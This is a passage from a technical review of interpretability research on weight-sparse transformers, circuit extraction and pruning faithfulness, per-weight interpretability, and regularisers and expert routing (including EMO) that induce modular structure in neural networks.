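The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It has to store which kind of quotation mark opened the string and close the string with the same kind.

In the first MLP layer, two neurons take the embedding of the opening quotation mark as input. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates which type it is.

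An attention head much later in the network copies the type to the end of the string. The head computes a key and a value for every earlier position and a query for the current one. It then outputs an average of the values, each weighted according to the product of its key and the query. Here the key comes from the detector, the value comes from the type neuron, and the query is nearly constant.

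If the query is 10, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 30 other positions, the opening mark gets $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 30)$, or about 99.9%, of the attention. If the type is +1 for double quotes and −1 for single quotes, the head outputs almost exactly +1 or −1, however long the string is. That output raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Gao and colleagues checked that this circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. The circuit still did the task when everything else was fixed at its average value, and the rest of the network did badly without it. They also checked how individual nodes behaved beyond the task. Throughout the training data, one node in the circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose that example for its clarity, and other nodes had less consistent meanings.

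Even this circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, which uses 9 of them to close strings. Gao and colleagues find this encouraging because a person could follow 41 edges without knowing the task in advance. But an engineer who deletes the circuit to remove the skill could also lose something useful that the other 32 edges carry.

### A bracket counter with many outside connections

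Closing a list is harder because the correct output depends on whether the list sits inside another one. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues describe, a channel in an attention head responds to each opening bracket. The head averages this channel over all positions, weighting them about equally, so its output is the share of positions that hold an opening bracket. A later head turns this share into a yes-or-no signal, and the model writes two closing brackets if the share is high enough.

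The model detects nesting from the average number of opening brackets per token, which falls as a list gets longer. If the cut-off were 0.07, the model would correctly classify a 20-token flat list with one opening bracket (0.05) and a 20-token nested list with two (0.1). But a 40-token nested list with two opening brackets also averages 0.05, so the model should treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the whole model, and it did fail on long nested lists. It also mistook a flat list for a nested one when an earlier comment contained an unmatched opening bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

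The simplified circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues removed some of these parts by hand because they seemed redundant, and rescaled what was left to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They say much the same about the circuit that tracks a variable's type, whose seven attention channels have 100 edges to the rest of the model.

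So a small circuit may not be a module. The number of edges inside it measures how much a person has to read to understand the task, but the edges that leave it better indicate what else removing it could disturb.

### Smaller circuits at a higher loss

The circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss (loss on ordinary Python text). This ratio was about the same whichever task loss the circuits had to reach.

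Part of such a difference could reflect how edges are counted. If 20 channels all connect to 20 neurons, the circuit has 400 edges. If only one weight in ten is nonzero, the same 40 nodes have about 40 edges, even though they divide the work in the same way. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found this effect in vision transformers pruned after training. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than in the dense model, which is close to what removing weights evenly would produce. The circuits' share of the surviving weights was no smaller than their share of the dense model's weights. In a comparison at equal accuracy to the full model, they contained slightly more nodes, although the weights had become more modular.

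Those models classified images and were far less sparse than OpenAI's, so the result doesn't refute the 16-fold figure. But it suggests that removing weights from a finished network may not reorganise the computation the way training under the sparsity restriction can. It also shows again that modular wiring doesn't guarantee modular function.

Gao and colleagues found that, in a network of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both loss and circuit size. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of ten nonzero weights per output. Doubling the number of inputs and outputs without adding nonzero weights reduces that average to five. The wider layer has four times as many possible positions for those weights,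 so it can compute more functions with the same number of them.

The number of possible connections in a layer grows with the square of its width. If each output keeps ten connections, a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100,000 nonzero weights among 100 million positions, or one in 1,000. A layer ten times as wide has a million among 10 billion, or one in 10,000. A processor that multiplies the zeros too then does 100 times as many multiplications for ten times as many nonzero weights.

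Gao and colleagues report that they could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

Training a sparse model on more text lowered its loss but generally made its circuits larger. A sparse model trained for longer could therefore catch up with a dense one but lose some of the simplicity that justified making its weights sparse.

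Sparser weights don't make a model simpler by every measure. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each node in a circuit could function with only two activation levels, on and off. At a fixed model size, this restriction generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy.

The loss doesn't seem to come from one kind of prediction. Tokens that were hard for dense models were mostly hard for sparse ones too, and the correlation was about as strong as between two dense models initialized with different random weights. If sparsity had made only one kind of prediction much worse, the correlation should have been lower. But some tokens, such as arbitrary variable names, are hard for any model, and these could produce much of the correlation. All the text was Python, so the result also can't show whether sparsity would harm logic more than memorised facts.

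### What the compute penalty consists of

The 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute applies to both training and inference (running the finished model). Gao and colleagues give this range without saying how much each cause contributes, but part of the breakdown can be worked out from their other figures.

Let $N$ be the number of weights in the sparse model including zeros, $K$ the number that are nonzero, and $M$ the number of weights in a dense model with the same loss. If both models process the same text and the sparse model's processor multiplies all its zeros, the penalty is

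$$\frac{N}{M} = \frac{N}{K} \times \frac{K}{M}.$$

The ratio $N/K$ measures the computation wasted on multiplying by zeros, and it is 1,000 when one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The ratio $K/M$ is the number of nonzero weights the sparse model needs for each weight in the dense one. It reflects both the sparse model's expressive power and how well it trains.

If the penalty were 100 when one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, $K/M$ would be 0.1, and each nonzero weight would match ten weights in a dense model. If it were 1,000 when one weight in 100 is nonzero, $K/M$ would be 10, and it would take ten nonzero weights to match one dense weight. Both cases are possible because the published range doesn't give the penalty at each level of sparsity.

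#### Hardware

Better programs could avoid some of the multiplications by zero. The H100's fast matrix circuits are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip, which can handle scattered weights. Based on speed alone, using the rest of the chip and skipping the zeros should be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it was faster below about 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers also takes time. If its running time kept falling in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, this method would be about ten times as fast as multiplying by every weight when one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. That could cut a 1,000-fold penalty at inference to about 100-fold on today's chips.

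Chips can also skip zeros in a fixed pattern of two in every four weights, which at best doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues measured a smaller speedup. They developed a faster way to find the largest weights and activations, because the standard sorting routine took up much of the running time.

Training is harder to speed up. Each layer needs three large matrix multiplications per step: one for its output, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and one for the gradient of its own weights. The first two involve the sparse weights and could skip the zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and its full result is used to decide which zeroed weights should become nonzero again. If the three multiplications take equal time, cutting the time for the first two to zero would speed up training only threefold.

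The optimiser also stores running averages of the gradient for every position, and discarding most of them made training worse. So part of the computation in training goes into searching for good connections, and a special chip wouldn't remove that part. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the search or running it only once every several steps.

#### Optimisation and expressive power

Several findings suggest that better optimisation would reduce the penalty. The models' many dead neurons waste compute, and Gao and colleagues don't think their procedure explores the possible arrangements of connections efficiently. They also tried an older method that penalises a smooth approximation of the number of nonzero weights. It gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, so the choice of method matters somewhat. The slow transition from a dense network may also be avoidable, because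 switching to sparse weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss in some experiments.

At moderate sparsity, neither optimisation nor expressive power seems to be a serious obstacle. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, trained language models while removing 20% to 80% of the weights in their linear layers. They found that the final loss depended on the average number of active weights over the run, $\bar N$, and the number of training tokens $D$:

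$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. This is the usual formula for dense models with $\bar N$ in place of the model's size. Suppose a model trains dense for a quarter of its steps, loses weights evenly over the next half until 20% are left, and then trains at 20%. Its average is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05, or 60% of the original number. It should match a dense model that is 60% of the original size and trains on the same text, although it ends with only a third as many weights as that model.

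Jin and colleagues count compute as if the processor skipped every zero, but their program only masked the weights, so the processor still handled the zeros. By their count, sparse training took no more compute than dense training to reach the same loss, so the extra compute in the range they tested came from hardware that didn't skip the zeros.

The formula can't extend to the OpenAI models. If the share of nonzero weights falls to one in 1,000 over the first half of training, the average over the whole run is still about 25%. The formula would then predict the same loss as a dense model a quarter of the size, which is a penalty of only about a factor of four even if every zero is counted. The reported penalty is at least 25 times that. Somewhere between one nonzero weight in five and one in 1,000, having so few nonzero weights must start to limit the model, whether because it can't represent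 a better solution or because training can't find one.

The zeros in a sparse network can be counted as lost expressive power or as extra compute, depending on which dense network it is compared with, though the sparse network does the same amount of arithmetic either way. It has less expressive power than a dense network of the same width. Compared with a dense network with the same number of nonzero weights, its connections can be arranged in more ways, but the processor spends extra compute on the zeros.

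To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to vary them one at a time. Counting only nonzero multiplications would remove the effect of the hardware. The experimenter could then train a new sparse network on data generated by a sparse network with known weights and the same number of connections. The new network would be able to represent the solution, so if its loss stayed above the original network's, the cause would be optimisation or too little data. Gao and colleagues report no such experiment, and they warn that settings changed between their experiments, so numbers from different plots are hard to compare.

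### Getting sparse circuits from a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, mentions two ways to avoid the penalty: more efficient training, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

Gao and colleagues tried extraction by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with small translators, which they call bridges, between them at every layer. Each bridge converts one model's activations into the other's, and training rewards mixtures of sparse and dense layers that still predict text well. In one test, the team found the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type, changed it from double to single, and translated the change back to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for lines that end in a colon had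 a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary, and the method still involves training a sparse model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid that by rewriting the dense weights themselves. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices with a limited number of nonzero entries. Between $A$ and $B$ sits a new set of units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The fit minimises the error on activations that really occur in the model:

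$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2.$$

Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices with sparse ones in models of up to 27 billion parameters. In the smallest GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices after further tuning the nonzero entries. Their method matched the accuracy of competing methods with less than 1% of the data those methods used to train their replacements. The circuits they found also typically had fewer edges than those from the other methods.

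If such rewriting works well, a sparse description of a model need not take hundreds of times the model's compute. But it describes what the dense model has already learned. It does not encourage the model to learn two capabilities in separate places, so it can't replace training that does.

### Do the circuits show what the model does?

The 16-fold figure depends on the pruning procedure, which rewards a circuit for doing the task with few nodes, whether or not it does the task the way the whole model does. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the work on simple English stories and tested whether the pruned circuits do the task the same way as the whole model.

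The replication partly supported the main result. It counted nodes instead of edges, which avoids the counting problem described above. On two tasks, matching a pronoun to a name and working out which of two people a pronoun refers to, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

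The researcher then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after a phrase with a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, as one would hope. But if pruning can assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned, finding a small circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it.

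Cancellation between nodes could explain how pruning can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Suppose three nodes add 3, 2 and −5 to the score of a word. Together they contribute nothing, but a procedure that is free to choose which nodes to delete can remove the third and leave a strong signal of 5. The model's normalisation layers can have a similar effect. They rescale activations to a standard size, so when pruning removes most of the signal, they amplify what is left. When the researcher froze the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

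Some nodes changed roles after pruning. One node responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned model. Another detected questions only in the pruned model. In the pronoun task, an attention head in the original model attended mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but its values were large only at names, so the circuit still gave the right answers without attending selectively to the name.

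The most damaging test used prompts outside the pruning set. In the task with two people, a sentence names one person, then another, and ends with a pronoun for the first. Every pruning prompt named a man and a woman, so a circuit could find the first person's gender or give the opposite of the second person's. These two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these prompts. Runs that differed only in their random start produced circuits that behaved completely differently.

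The replication's criticism is limited to the pruning procedure and barely addresses whether sparse training is worthwhile. The researcher also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values, an important difference from the original. The researcher chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

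Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. They found that a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on random text, was much harder to pass than freezing nodes at their averages. Their best evidence is that the bracket-counting circuit predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made, which an invented circuit would be unlikely to do. That supports the few circuits they studied by hand, but the average over 20 tasks has no such check. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a pruning method that also requires faithfulness.

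### What individual weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one nonzero weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change in a large body of text. A language model then describes those places with a short rule, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", written as a Python function.

To test a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. With $L_0$ for the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ for the loss without the weight and $L_f$ for the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, they define

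$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They also calculate recovery for the places where the rule doesn't apply, and call this the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves a rise of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition is needed because a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

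The strictest measure also requires the average score to hold up over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The replication's two story models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data. Looser measures give higher figures. The study's abstract reports 12% to 31% for sparse models, and the abstract of its conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Using a different language model to write the rules also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four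 models kept the same order.

This evidence doesn't depend on the pruning procedure, so it answers part of the replication's criticism. Sparse training seems to give some weights a narrower function. The method has its own bias, because a dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one often has too little effect to measure. But sparse models also did better when the comparison was limited to weights with similar effects.

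By the strictest measure, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. The descriptions are rules for when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most concern a single token or its neighbours. A weight that depended on the subject of a whole document would count as undescribed even if its function were clear.

Weights that feed the same neuron can have different functions, even in a network with very few connections. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted its 20 most influential incoming weights into five groups. Some raise the neuron's activity at verbs of speech, some lower it at verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation, to "would" and "could", or to particular words. Deleting the neuron would remove all of these functions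 at once, even though it has one recognisable meaning.

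## Can penalties or modular architectures bring out modules more cheaply?

Sparse transformers like Gao and colleagues' need a lot of compute partly because they restrict every weight, including those inside a part that could safely stay dense. A developer who only wants separate parts could restrict the connections between them, penalise mixing, or control which part handles which input. These methods add little computation to each training step, so their overhead depends mainly on how strongly they must be applied and how much accuracy the network loses.

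### How few connections are few enough?

In the digit experiment described at the start, two of Béna and Goodman's three measures of specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the two halves were left. With 100 units on each side, 1% is still 100 connections in each direction. These can carry far more than the one bit the halves need to exchange, which may be why the threshold is so low.

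Their three measures ask how closely each half is tied to each digit. For the first, they put a bottleneck of five units between each half and its output, froze the trained network, and retrained only the last connections to name one digit or the other. The bottleneck is necessary because without it the retrained connections can name the digit even when the half's own weights are random. For the second, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best name a given digit and counted how many lie in each half. For the third, they held one digit fixed, changed the other, and checked how similar a half's activity stayed. Each measure becomes a score

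$$S = \frac{m_{\text{own}} - m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{own}} + m_{\text{other}}},$$

where $m_{\text{own}}$ is the result for the half's own digit and $m_{\text{other}}$ the result for the other one. A half that can name its own digit 90% of the time and the other 60% of the time scores 0.2. If it names the other digit only 10% of the time, which is chance, it scores 0.8. The weight-mask measure was the least demanding of the three, but even that one rose substantially only when less than about 11% of the cross-connections were in place.

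In their larger study, Béna and Goodman found that accuracy improved as they added cross-connections, which they attribute to the extra parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost at extreme sparsity came from poor communication between the halves. They found other ways to make the halves specialise. When both halves saw both digits, the size of the halves mattered most, and they specialised once neither was big enough to recognise two digits. When each half had its own output, one half often made all the decisions and learned both digits.

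Specialisation also changed over time, dropping as soon as the halves exchanged information over many connections. A part can therefore be specialised at one step and not at the next. These results all come from toy networks, and the experimenters had built the two categories (first digit and second digit) into the wiring.

### Charging for connections

A penalty in the loss lets training choose which connections to remove. The simplest kind charges for the size of every weight:

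$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \sum |w|^{\gamma}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 2$ gives weight decay, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the sum of absolute weights, known as L1 or lasso. As in the earlier example, weight decay gives a smaller penalty for reading a signal from two units with weights of ½ than from one with a weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases. With $\gamma = ½$, the penalty is about 1.41 for two connections and 1 for one, which favours a single connection. L1 also pushes an unneeded weight towards zero with constant force, while the push from weight decay fades as the weight shrinks.

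None of these penalties depends on which units a weight connects, so they can leave a sparse tangle. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) tried to fix this with brain-inspired modular training, in *Seeing is Believing*. They gave every unit a position in space and charged for length, roughly

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between units $i$ and $j$. This imitates the cost of nerve fibres. Two units that work on the same problem become cheaper to connect if they sit close together, but gradient descent changes weights and can't move units. The method therefore also swaps units within a layer from time to time, along with all their weights, which shortens connections without changing the network's output. The networks were small, and the aim was to produce wiring that a person could read. Béna and Goodman remark that two studies of connection costs both needed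 some additional technique before modules appeared.

### Multiplying weights by activity

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) derives a penalty from the effects of noise. Its toy task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different curve computed from one input. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units could solve the task with four separate pathways, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later. Adding noise of a constant size to the units didn't change this, but noise that grew with a unit's activity produced four separate pathways.

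If the variance of the noise in a unit is proportional to the square of its activity $h$, the error it passes on is proportional to $h^2$ times the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights. One can therefore leave out the noise and add that quantity to the loss:

$$L_{\text{WA}} = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, h_j^2 .$$

A unit with an activity of 2 and outgoing weights of 3 and 1 adds 2² × (3² + 1²) = 40 to the penalty. A unit with no outgoing weights adds nothing however active it is, so it stays available for later use. A penalty on activity alone left many units permanently dead. If the noise has a constant size, the activity $h$ drops out of the formula, leaving ordinary weight decay, which doesn't change when the units are rotated.

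In a linear network, the new penalty doesn't favour separation either. Suppose two units carry independent signals $a$ and $b$, each with a mean square of 1, and each feeds its own output with a weight of 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the units carry $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ instead, each still has a mean square of 1, and the squares of its two outgoing weights, $\pm 1/\sqrt2$, still add up to 1. The penalty is therefore still 2, which is consistent with Qian and colleagues' linear networks staying mixed. With ReLU units, separation probably lowers the penalty because a unit that receives both inputs bends its output along a diagonal where neither target curve bends. Other units must cancel that bend, and their activity adds to the penalty.

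Networks with tanh or sigmoid units became less modular under the same penalty. Similarly, Saha and colleagues' tanh networks mixed tasks that softplus networks kept separate. Dropout helped, as expected, since the noise it adds also grows with activity.

To measure modularity, Qian and colleagues compared the sources of the units' incoming weights and computed the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix with one zero eigenvalue for each group of units that shares no sources with the rest. Four cleanly separated strands give four eigenvalues near 0 and the others near 1, so they used the gap between the fourth and fifth as the score. The score measures wiring, but in this task a strand's wiring nearly determines its function, because it can't use inputs it isn't connected to.

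The penalty still allowed the network to mix inputs where the task required it. In one version of the task, two of the outputs depended on combinations of the same two inputs. The first hidden layer had three groups, one of which mixed those two inputs, and the later layers had four. When the task required mixing at the end, the network kept four groups until the last layer.

Adding more real noise to a small network gave cleaner strands but a higher loss. The penalty is meant to avoid that trade-off. With enough training data, penalised networks beat networks with weight decay in a test that added noise to their units, though such a test favours a penalty derived from noise.

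A bigger problem was the amount of data needed before the strands appeared. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples that lie close together in every direction. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows roughly as $D m^D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the number of examples needed along one of them. If $m$ is 5, four inputs need about 2,500 examples and eight need about 3.1 million. A learner given the division in advance could need only about $m$ examples, since each example would train all the strands at once. The penalty saves the developer from specifying the modules, but the network then needs much more data.

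### Does plain L1 work after all?

Qian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty made a small linear network sparse but not modular. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same pair of numbers. Then they switched off one weight at a time and recorded how much each result changed. For each result, they kept at most a quarter of the weights in each layer, choosing those that had affected it most, and tested whether the remaining network could still compute it.

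With an L1 penalty, these subnetworks kept most of their accuracy on their own rule and lost more on the others. Without it, they were larger and did worse on their own rule. Weight decay gave larger subnetworks and lower accuracy than L1, as the two-unit example would suggest. Selecting the subnetworks involved no training, so it was less likely to assemble a new skill than the methods in mask studies such as the one by Csordás and colleagues.

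Shi and colleagues also used a score that rises when the effects of the selected weights are concentrated on fewer rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak one, and 0.883 with one five times as strong. Doubling the strength again did not raise the score further (0.874). The first layer stayed much less specialised at every strength, so processing was apparently shared across rules near the input and became specialised later.

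The two L1 results probably differ because Qian and colleagues looked for groups with separate sources, while Shi and colleagues looked for weights with separate effects. All five arithmetic rules use the same two numbers, so a network could have rule-specific weights without separate clusters in its wiring.

Shi and colleagues also reconstructed one of the combined calculations without retraining, by connecting the extracted parts differently. Csordás and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had learned the same addition twice. But the main accuracy figures don't show whether the penalty made the full network worse, because each figure is a subnetwork's accuracy divided by that of the full network it came from. The experimenters also supplied the rules, so the match with human categories is partly built into the test.

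### Routing inputs to modules

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) states that a penalty that directly favors clusters in the weights can lower accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful functions. The alternative is to control which units each input uses, without penalizing the weights.

Mixture-of-experts models already do this. For each token $x$, a router gives every expert a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the largest shares and adds their outputs:

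$$\text{output} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i\, E_i(x).$$

Without a balancing term, a router may send almost all tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training and are sent even more tokens. Developers therefore add the term $n\sum_i f_i P_i$ to the training loss, where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one used per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, while sending every token to one expert with full confidence gives 4. The term keeps all the experts in use but doesn't reward dividing tokens by subject.

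*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested learned routers on synthetic data with known rules. Modules that divided the work correctly could help, but routers trained together with their modules often failed to find that division. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025), experts of different sizes also failed to form stable pathways by themselves. The model needed extra pressures, including a penalty for using the more complex experts.

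Rossigneux and Haroun do without a separate router. They divide a layer of 512 units into 4, 8 or 16 modules and keep only the module that responds most strongly to an image. The strengths of the responses become shares $q$, and training adds

$$L_{\text{route}} = \text{average of } H(q) \;-\; H(\bar q),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread, and $\bar q$ is the average of the shares over a batch of images. Take two images and two modules. If each image clearly prefers a different module, the first term is 0, the second is log 2, and the total is about −0.69. If both prefer the same module, the total is 0. It is also 0 if neither has a preference. The loss therefore rewards confident choices that vary from image to image, without using any labels.

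On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the network scored within about one percentage point of the ordinary one. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Training used class labels for the main task but included no information about which classes belonged together.

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same routing loss in which all the modules stayed active. Its modules also specialized in certain classes, but they depended on each other and didn't work well alone. Training apparently has to switch some modules off to produce ones that can work alone. Even then, the modules occupied only one or two layers, with shared convolutional layers before and a shared classifier after, so the network was still far from being made of removable parts.

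### EMO: one pool of experts per document

The experts in standard mixture-of-experts language models often specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation. A single paragraph therefore uses nearly all of them, and no small group is enough to handle a subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changes this by requiring all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from the same pool during training. This relies on most documents staying on one subject. The work comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of California, Berkeley.

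The router picks the pool by averaging its shares over the document. Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool size is two, each token uses one expert, and the document has three tokens:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "virus" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "infects" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

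An ordinary router would send "the" to expert 4, which might handle articles in every document. Here the pool contains only experts 1 and 2, so "the" goes to expert 2, which has to learn to handle articles as well. This is the same duplication as in the plural-noun example. EMO reduces it with one shared expert that processes every token.

Wang and colleagues balance the load over a large set of documents, so that different documents use different experts. Balancing it over a few documents at a time would push each document to spread over many experts, which is the opposite of the aim. They also draw the pool size at random for each document. In a shorter run with the pool fixed at 32 experts, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was 36.6% with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all of them. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with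 all of them.

The main model has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and each token uses eight of them. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1 trillion tokens. For each exam subject, they ranked the experts by their average share on a few example questions and deleted all but the top ones. They also took a standard model trained on 1 trillion tokens and applied the document restriction only in a final phase of 50 billion tokens.

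| Experts kept | EMO, MMLU score | Restricted only in final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

A standard mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 points when it kept 25% of its experts and 15 points when it kept 12.5%. EMO lost only about 3 points at 12.5%, but guessing would score 25% on this four-choice exam, so the loss was about a sixth of EMO's score above chance. Keeping fewer experts saves memory but doesn't reduce the computation per token, since each token still uses eight. The last column suggests that a brief restriction late in training can induce some of the structure, but that restricting from the start works better.

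The full EMO scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU than a standard model with the same design and training data, but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four groups of tests, so Wang and colleagues are a little generous in saying that it matches the standard model. It was also behind on those four in the shorter runs of 130 billion tokens.

A drop of one or two points can be equivalent to losing a sizeable share of the training. Going from 130 billion to 1 trillion tokens raised the standard model's scores on the four groups of tests by 3.5 to 8.7 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, EMO did as well on these tests as a standard model trained on 63% to 66% as much text, which is a compute ratio of about 0.65. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two training lengths and on score differences small enough to be partly noise, and the same calculation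 for MMLU would put EMO ahead.

EMO's small subsets also do poorly on MMLU's catch-all "other" category. Subsets of 32 and 8 experts did worse there than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat such models in the named subjects. Wang and colleagues consider this natural for a modular model, which seems fair, since answering a miscellaneous set of questions requires many modules at once.

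EMO's groups resemble human categories much more than a standard model's do. Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts they used, and in EMO they found groups such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. The standard model's clusters were things like prepositions and definite articles. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a health article, whose tokens would almost all fall into EMO's health cluster. In the standard model, the largest share would go to a cluster for possessives and articles. A language model named the clusters, so they may be less neat than their names make them sound. But a separate comparison using 24 subject labels found that EMO used more distinct sets of experts for unrelated subjects, mainly in the later layers. Shi and colleagues saw the same difference between early and late layers in their arithmetic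 networks.

These experiments show that a small group of experts is nearly enough for a subject, but not that the rest of the model can't do the subject without that group. Bair and colleagues' attention heads were the opposite, necessary for arithmetic but not sufficient. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts for gambling or hazardous biology, but they present this as a future use. Since every document's pool must handle ordinary English, and pools can overlap, deleting the "biology" experts might leave much of the model's knowledge of biology in place or damage its chemistry. In another preliminary test, Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but didn't do as well as the group alone, so the group wasn't fully independent of the rest of the model.

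### Inducing and enforcing the same division

In a small experiment, *The Neural Division of Labor* (Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze, 2026) compares a loss that encourages separation with wiring that guarantees it. The paper trains image classifiers and then converts them into spiking networks, whose units send pulses only when their input passes a threshold. Such networks can save energy on specialised "neuromorphic" chips if few units fire.

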